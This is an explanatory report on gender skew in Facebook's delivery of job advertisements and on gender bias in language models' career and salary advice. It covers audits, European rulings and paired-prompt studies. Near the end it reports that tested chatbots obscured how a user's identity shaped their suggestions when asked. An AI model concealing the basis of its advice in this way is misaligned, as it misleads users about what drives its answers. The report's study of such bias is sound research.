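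On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the expected direction. Women made up a larger share of the audience for Instacart than for Domino's, for Netflix than for Nvidia, and for the jeweller than for the car dealer. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons reached significance, and it did so narrowly. With nine tests, the chance of at least one significant result is about 37% even if no skew exists.

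The LinkedIn result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small skew. With audiences the size of those in the driver example, a gap of less than about 6.5 percentage points would usually go undetected. LinkedIn also withholds the location of viewers in counties where very few people saw the advertisement, which left the gender of 31% to 44% of viewers unknown.

The researchers then repeated the Facebook tests with the ad objective set to reaching as many people as possible instead of finding likely applicants. The gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant skew. Employers can therefore reduce the skew by choosing a different objective, but they cannot remove it. Imana and colleagues argue that the platform is responsible for the remaining skew, since the advertiser asked only for reach.

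The paired ads control for qualifications but not for interest. Women may prefer Instacart's work to Domino's, perhaps because the hours or risks differ, and Facebook may have predicted that correctly. Even if it did, a woman who wanted to deliver pizzas would be less likely to hear of the job. Whether that is acceptable is partly a legal question, and an average difference in interest is not a difference in qualifications.

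### Mechanics and preschool teachers in six countries

Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, brought similar evidence to European regulators. In its first test, in the UK in 2021, it advertised four real jobs and found that Facebook showed the mechanic's job almost entirely to men and the nursery nurse's almost entirely to women. Its later tests covered France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. The group specified only that viewers be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and chose clicks as the objective (Global Witness, *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, 2023). According to an interview by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, the vacancies came from the job site Indeed, and the group used gender-neutral images and wording.

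The table combines the British figures with results published by Ekklesia, a British news site and think tank, and results that the French regulator later considered.

| Where | Job | Audience reached |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Six countries | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
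| Six countries | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Childcare worker | 94% women |
| France | Pilot | 85% men |

These percentages depend partly on who uses Facebook. In a country where most users are men, even an unbiased system would show every vacancy mostly to men. Comparing two advertisements largely avoids this problem if they ran in the same places at the same times, because a surplus of male users would then raise both ratios of men to women by the same factor. The mechanic's vacancy reached about 10 men for each woman and the preschool teacher's about 0.27, so the first ratio is nearly 37 times the second.

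The six-country figures are also averages that leave out some variation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* reproduces CNN's coverage, which mentions exceptions to the pattern in India and South Africa.

Global Witness's figures don't establish its claim that Facebook makes existing bias worse as well as copying it. In the United States, women are 1.8% of car mechanics and 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers, so both advertisements reached more mixed audiences than the American workforce in those jobs. The comparison is rough because the United States was not among the six countries.

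### What buying advertisements cannot reveal

Advertisers see totals for each advertisement, broken down by age, gender or place. Imana and colleagues could not see users' profiles, interests or browsing, so they could not tell which information affected who saw a vacancy. None of the audits shows that page likes caused the skew.

Facebook's delivery system may directly use the gender that users state in their profiles. It may also use likes, clicks and other behaviour that indirectly reveals gender. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) cites a 2020 remark by Facebook that the advertisements people see depend on what they do both on and off the platform, which would include visits to other websites. Competition from other advertisers adds to any effect of the system's predictions.

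Removing stated gender from the system would change little if other data about users act as proxies for it. Only Meta, Facebook's owner, could test for this, either by training the predictor with and without particular kinds of data and comparing the audiences, or by comparing women and men whose recorded behaviour is similar.

The audits also record only who saw an advertisement. They don't measure how many of the others would have applied for the job if they had seen it, or how many found it elsewhere. Missing an advertisement could do a person little harm if the vacancy appears on every job site, but more if the employer advertises it only on Facebook. The people affected cannot easily judge the harm themselves. Ali and colleagues point out that a reader can pick up a magazine aimed at someone else, but a Facebook user has no practical way to see the advertisements that others get.

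### The Dutch ruling of February 2025

In 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to investigate whether Meta discriminated by gender and age (Prakken d'Oliveira, *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*). On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled in opinion 2025-17 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job advertisements to users in the Netherlands.

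Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of their gender, while indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking practice that puts one gender at a particular disadvantage. Indirect discrimination need not be intentional, and under EU law a company can justify it by showing that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The concept of indirect discrimination suits ad delivery well, because showing people what they are likely to click on looks neutral.

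The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, set out the Institute's reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must provide it without discriminating. Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to refute. This shift in the burden of proof is important because Meta, unlike the complainants, could examine the algorithm.

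According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use data on gender, but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute reasoned that a system that learns from clicks can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. It held that Meta must investigate how far this happens and take measures to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

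HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that Meta declined to comment on the ruling. When Global Witness published its results in 2023, the company replied that it does not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender. That reply addressed how advertisers choose an audience, but the tests examined how Facebook then delivered the ads. Ali and colleagues had already warned that limits on targeting would not fix delivery and could make it more influential, since advertisers who must choose broad audiences leave more of the selection to the platform.

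The Institute's opinions are not legally binding, and this one imposed no fine. The complainants would have to go to court to obtain an enforceable order. MediaLaws reported that they were considering their next steps and were willing to work with Meta on a fairer system.

### The French ruling of October 2025

Global Witness and women's organisations including the Fondation des Femmes made the French complaint. The Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that handles discrimination complaints in France, decided it on 10 October 2025. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarises the decision, numbered 2025-182, without naming the platform.

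The Défenseur relied on the test in which Facebook showed a childcare job to an audience that was 94% women and a pilot's job to one that was 85% men, and on research about discrimination by algorithms. It concluded that the results created a presumption of indirect discrimination by sex. It found harm to both men and women, since each group was less likely to see vacancies in jobs held mostly by the other. Women could lose more if the mostly male jobs paid better.

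The Défenseur recommended that Meta take the measures needed to make job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave it three months. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* adds that the company was assessing its options.

This decision is not binding either. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can order it to act by a certain date and, if it still does nothing, publish a special report naming it. These steps put pressure on a company through its reputation, but they are not court judgments. The three months ended in January 2026. The Défenseur's annual report, published that April, describes the recommendation but mentions no further step.

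As of December 2026, neither ruling appears to have led to a court order or a public change in how Facebook delivers job advertisements in the two countries. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann still presented the Dutch ruling itself as the achievement, because it had officially established the discrimination.

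### What non-discriminatory delivery would require

Both authorities told Meta to deal with the skew, but neither prescribed a method. Ali and colleagues suggest several. Facebook could stop predicting who will be interested in job advertisements and show them to a random sample of the audience. It could move vacancies to a separate section where people search for them. It could also let advertisers ask for a balanced audience, or build a fairness condition into the delivery system.

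Switching off the predictions would not be enough to show job advertisements equally to men and women if advertisers also compete harder for women. In the garage example, it would lower men's share of views from 65% to 56%. To reach 50%, Facebook would have to treat the vacancy as worth 3.75 cents in women's auctions instead of 3, and either the employer or Facebook would bear the cost.

Balancing delivery between men and women could also reduce the number of responses. If 3% of men and 2% of women actually would click, 1,000 views by men would bring the garage 30 clicks, while 500 views by men and 500 by women would bring 25. That is a moderate loss in exchange for telling women about the job, but an employer with a small budget might notice it. These figures are based on present click rates, and women might click more often on mechanics' vacancies if they saw more of them.

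Requiring equal shares would be a form of demographic parity, and it would place little burden on users, since they can ignore an advertisement. Regulators would still have to choose the comparison group. The target for women could be half of all viewers, their share of Facebook's users or their share of people looking for work, and these three figures could differ.

### The United States and the EU's AI Act

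US law prohibits discrimination in job advertising, but it is less clear who is liable when a platform causes the discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, but Imana and colleagues are uncertain whether it applies to advertising platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what others publish. Facebook has cited Section 230 in its defence, arguing that advertisers decide where and when their advertisements appear. Ali and colleagues argue that their results make this claim misleading, because Facebook itself selects the viewers.

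Lawsuits have changed targeting more than delivery. In 2019, Facebook settled several cases by stopping US advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. In 2022, it settled a Justice Department case over housing by agreeing to build a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce differences between the two groups. Global Witness objects that this settlement covers only housing and US users. Meta said in 2023 that it would extend the system to US job advertisements.

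Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organisation of women drivers, asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to investigate what the organisation called systemic gender and age discrimination by Meta in job advertising. The Commission is the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

A case about education may settle some of the legal questions first. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, filed in Washington, D.C., in February 2025, a civil rights group alleges that Facebook steers for-profit colleges' advertisements towards Black users and public universities' advertisements towards white users. The court allowed the case to proceed that July. It concerns race rather than gender and relies on the District's own laws, but it raises a similar question of whether a platform is responsible for a skew that the advertiser did not request.

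The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems intended for recruitment, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". Companies that supply such systems must assess and manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act exempts some listed systems from these duties if they pose little risk, but not if they profile people, as behaviour-based delivery does.

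Meta could still argue that its system is intended for advertising in general, not for recruitment. That argument looks weaker where the company asks advertisers to label job advertisements and applies special rules to them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The equal treatment laws behind the Dutch and French rulings already apply.

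## Career advice from language models

Anyone can ask a chatbot which job or degree would suit them. A chatbot is a conversational language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Islam and colleagues had to train their recommender on thousands of people's likes and careers, but a language model doesn't need such records because its training text already links tastes, gender and jobs. Its advice draws on what the person has typed, which may include their interests, their name, a CV or months of earlier conversations.

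Like other career predictors, a language model that can guess a person's gender may not use that guess when it gives career advice, so researchers have to test the guess and the advice separately.

### Guessing gender and occupation from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from ordinary text. It concluded that models could do this at a previously unattainable scale. Neither anonymising the text nor the safety training models had at the time prevented it.

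Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to predict each person's gender from the remaining messages.

| | Women (360) | Men (697) |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model recognised | 50% | 89% |
| Share of these guesses that were correct | 76% | 79% |

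The model predicted gender correctly for about 76% of people, compared with 66% for labelling everyone a man. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, typically because they had asked about topics such as Linux, software engineering or finance. Being labelled a man may protect such a woman from stereotyped career advice, but it doesn't help a woman who mostly asks about recipes and would also make a good engineer.

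A single conversation reveals much less about a user's gender. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave 7,481 separate conversations to Kimi K2.6, the most powerful model in their study. It identified the user's gender correctly in 58.6% of them, compared with 49.8% for always choosing the most common gender.

Shopping records are closer to likes. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) gave five models the Amazon purchases of 3,449 Americans, about half of them women, with an average of 272 items each. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicted gender with F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.70, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Kosinski and colleagues did better using likes and a model they had trained for the task. Some errors reflected stereotypes that the data contradicted. All five models associated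 vehicle lift kits and DVD players with men, although women in the sample bought them more often.

A chatbot seldom needs to guess a user's occupation. About 35% of the 1.24 million messages that Zaman and Garimella collected contained personal information. Of those, a quarter were about work or education and only 0.3% were about gender. When a model does have to guess an occupation and gets it wrong, it tends to choose a neighbouring category. Davoudi and colleagues found this in most of the errors their models made with Twitter users.

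### Prompts that differ in one detail

Researchers use paired prompts to test whether gender changes a language model's career advice. They write a request twice and change only the gender cue, for example by replacing "Emily" with "Jack". The interests, qualifications and question stay the same, so a systematic difference between the answers must come from the cue. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers run each version many times. They also use several names, because a name can suggest age, class or ethnicity as well as gender.

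Researchers who test a chatbot for gender bias by changing a user's hobby instead of their name can't isolate the effect of gender. The chatbot might suggest fashion to someone who designs clothes because the work matches the hobby, or because it infers that the person is a woman. Researchers can separate these effects by varying both the name and the hobby.

| | Designs clothes | Builds model aircraft | Difference (points) |
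|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| Man's name | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| No name | 12% | 48% | 36 |

Changing only the name makes a difference of 10 points, which is the effect of gender, while changing only the hobby makes a difference of 30 points, which may be good advice. Without a name, the difference between the hobbies grows to 36 points, and the extra 6 points come from the gender that the model infers from the hobby. The figures fit a model that treats a clothes designer as a woman 80% of the time and an aircraft builder as a woman 20% of the time. For example, the figure for clothes designers is 10% with a woman's name and 20% with a man's, so without a name it would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

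This calculation assumes that a name determines which gender the model attributes to a person, which is not always true. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 artificial conversations in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, and trained simple classifiers to estimate a user's gender and other attributes from the internal numbers of three small models. Tastes that people associate with women or men shifted these estimates. With Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was wrong for up to 38.6% of users who stated their gender but then mentioned tastes associated with another gender.

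Users would have trouble noticing this. When users who had not stated their gender asked the model what it was, the model hardly ever named the gender their stereotyped tastes suggested.

### Jobs and majors suggested to women and men

In an early test, *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that both ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA were more likely to recommend secretarial work to women. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) found gender bias in the job recommendations of every model it tested. One of them, the Basque model Latxa, suggested some types of occupation to almost no women or non-binary people, but a check of its suggestions overall would have missed this because they were spread fairly evenly over the types.

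*Where Should I Study?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on choice of major. It asked Llama and Gemma models to recommend degree programmes. The recommendations matched men's stated interests better than women's, and with Gemma the match was worst for transgender users. Even when the prompt emphasised a strong engineering background, women got many suggestions in social policy. These suggestions are hard to defend as guesses about what women prefer, because the prompt already gave better information about the individual.

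A model's instructions can greatly affect which careers it suggests. In their experiment in which students wrote career plans, Hossain and colleagues also had the model write career essays by itself. When it was instructed to follow stereotypes, 93.5% of its essays about women suggested a female-dominated occupation and none suggested a male-dominated one. With a neutral instruction, it favoured male-dominated occupations for both genders. Users normally can't see the instructions that a company gives its chatbot, so they would not know if it had been told to follow stereotypes.

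Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. They gave every version to five models, some of them old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. In the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior human resources expert, each model estimated a salary and suggested ten jobs.

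The suggested jobs were only slightly more managerial for men. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, its first five suggestions for the female and male versions of a résumé had between two and three jobs in common on average. Some of that difference would appear even if the model read the same résumé twice. The gap in salary estimates was more consistent. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

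The female and male versions also described the person differently. A woman might be "empathetic" and a man "decisive", because recommendation letters and job advertisements often use such words differently for women and men. Keita and colleagues therefore varied the descriptions in 300 résumés separately from the name, title and pronouns, using four models in both roles.

| What changed from female to male | Cases in which the salary estimate rose |
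|---|---|
| Name, title and pronouns, as an ordinary recruiter | 3 of 4 |
| Name, title and pronouns, as a senior expert | 1 of 4 |
| Descriptive words, in both roles | 8 of 8 |

Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Removing a name from a request for career advice would therefore leave part of the gap if women and men describe themselves differently.

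Gender seems to matter more when a model knows little else about someone. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) compared the salaries that two older models recommended for female and male names, with and without a biography of the candidate. Adding a biography reduced the average size of the gap from 3.75% to 1.17% for Llama 3 and from 1.13% to 0.73% for GPT-3.5. School-leavers could be affected more than experienced workers, since they have less to put in a biography.

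### Different goals for women and men

The best evidence on more recent models concerns negotiating a job offer, not choosing a career. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) began with 6,000 open-ended requests for advice from imaginary marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants. Stating that the person was a man instead of a woman raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average.

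In a second, preregistered experiment, Born and colleagues signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. These gaps were small to moderate compared with the ordinary variation in each model's answers. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would exceed one for a woman 54% to 65% of the time, depending on the model.

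The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate for. The table shows some of the largest differences as odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds of a higher ranking were twice as high for that gender.

| Ranked higher for women | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Shares or stock options | 1.64 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Help with relocation | 1.59 |
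| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance pay | 1.37 |
| Reduced hours | 1.48 | Salary increases | 1.33 |

Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each item with being a family's breadwinner or its caregiver. The models' gender differences correlated with these ratings, with an absolute correlation of 0.71. The prompts did not mention children or family.

The models may have learned what women and men tend to want, which might justify part of the difference in priorities but does not explain why a woman should ask for a lower salary for the same job. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is discrimination even if the average is accurate. They also cite research in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more similar once people saw the long-term cost in pay. Men can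 lose out too, since the chatbot is less likely to suggest parental leave to a father who would like it.

The experiment did not involve real users, so it does not show whether people follow the advice. It also covered only English requests from candidates in the United States with names typical of white Americans.

A user's name can affect a chatbot's answers only if the chatbot has access to it. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The name was the most common item in its memory feature, which stores facts for later conversations. Measurements of harmful gender bias were nearly the same (correlation 0.97) whether the name came from this memory or from a profile the user had written.

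### Hints from hobbies and earlier conversations

Results are much less consistent when the cue is not a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, stated gender and real earlier conversations as cues in requests for medical, legal and salary advice. In all three models tested, including GPT-5.2, the direction of the gender gap in salary advice depended on the cue. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) let models pick up gender from the way people wrote, and found that the models recommended higher salaries for women, the opposite of Born and colleagues' result. The difference in cues may help explain why the two results differ.

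The gaps also seem to be much smaller when the model has only an earlier conversation to go on. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) placed questions about a job offer after real conversations on other subjects. Each question fully described the job and the candidate's experience, so the earlier conversation should not have affected the answer. They tested three mid-sized models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B). In one set of conversations, the salary gaps between genders were statistically significant but only around $100.

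The topic of the conversation mattered more. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to two users. The groups are defined by attributes such as gender, age and ethnicity.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Users from the same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Users from different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added over $170 to the difference in recommended salaries, while changing the group added at most $14. With Llama, conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and conversations about budgeting or looking for work led to lower ones. Many of these users were randomly assigned their opening question, so users' choice of topic cannot fully explain its effect.

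When people choose their own topics, the topic can act as a proxy for gender, much as liking a Facebook page can. In conversations where users chose the topic, men were more likely to discuss machine learning and sport, and women recipes and travel. Controlling for topic reduced the influence of gender and other personal attributes by a median of 14%, so topics explained only part of that influence.

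A person's full chat history could have a larger effect than one conversation, because it reveals gender more clearly. Two of these studies include Llama 3.3 70B, which allows a rough estimate. From full histories, the model classified 50% of women and about 8% of men as women, a difference of 42 percentage points. If its salary advice depended on this classification as it does on a name, the gap would be about 42% of the $1,594 gap between names, or $670. Nobody has tested this directly, and writing style and topics could add to the gap or reverse it.

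None of these experiments gave a language model someone's page likes or film ratings and asked it to recommend a career. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest evidence, a study by Neumann and colleagues. In that study, telling a model that the user liked action films or sport produced more bias in how it allocated opportunities than telling it the user's gender. However, Weeber and colleagues tested seven models themselves and found stronger effects when the prompt stated the user's identity than when it only hinted at it.

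The salary results also don't fully apply to choosing a career. An interest in machine learning should not change the pay for a marketing job, but it is a good reason to suggest computer science. Tastes would therefore affect career suggestions more, and much of that effect would be useful. Isolating the part that comes from inferred gender would require varying gender and interests together, as in the engineering example. *Where Should I Study?* came closest to this by combining a stated gender with an engineering background.

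### Attempts to reduce the effect

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to stereotype. Luca and colleagues added such an instruction when they asked models to guess gender from purchases. The F1 score fell by only 0.008 on average, although the models declined or failed to answer in 2% to 7% of cases. In the 2026 study of earlier conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base their advice on any user characteristics. The instruction worked for political questions but not for salaries.

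A developer can also change a model's internal numbers while it is answering. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández used their classifiers to find a direction for each gender, then pushed the numbers towards the gender that the user had stated. This largely overcame the influence of stereotyped tastes, though pushing too hard produced nonsense. When the user had not stated a gender, they pushed the numbers towards "no information", but this made the models' answers refer to the stereotyped group even more often. Most people who ask for career advice probably don't mention their gender.

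Chatbots could also tell users when their identity has influenced a suggestion. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) recommends this, but found that the models tested obscured the influence when users asked about it. The study concerned race, and the models are now old. Born and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they point out that a company could design personalised advice to counteract stereotypes, for example by making sure that women hear about shares and promotion.

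Users can run a crude paired test by opening a new chat with memory switched off and asking the same question under a different name. They cannot do this with Facebook's job advertisements, because they cannot see which ones other people get. But one pair of answers shows very little, because the suggestions might have differed even under the same name. A user would have to repeat the question many times to detect differences as small as most of those in these studies.
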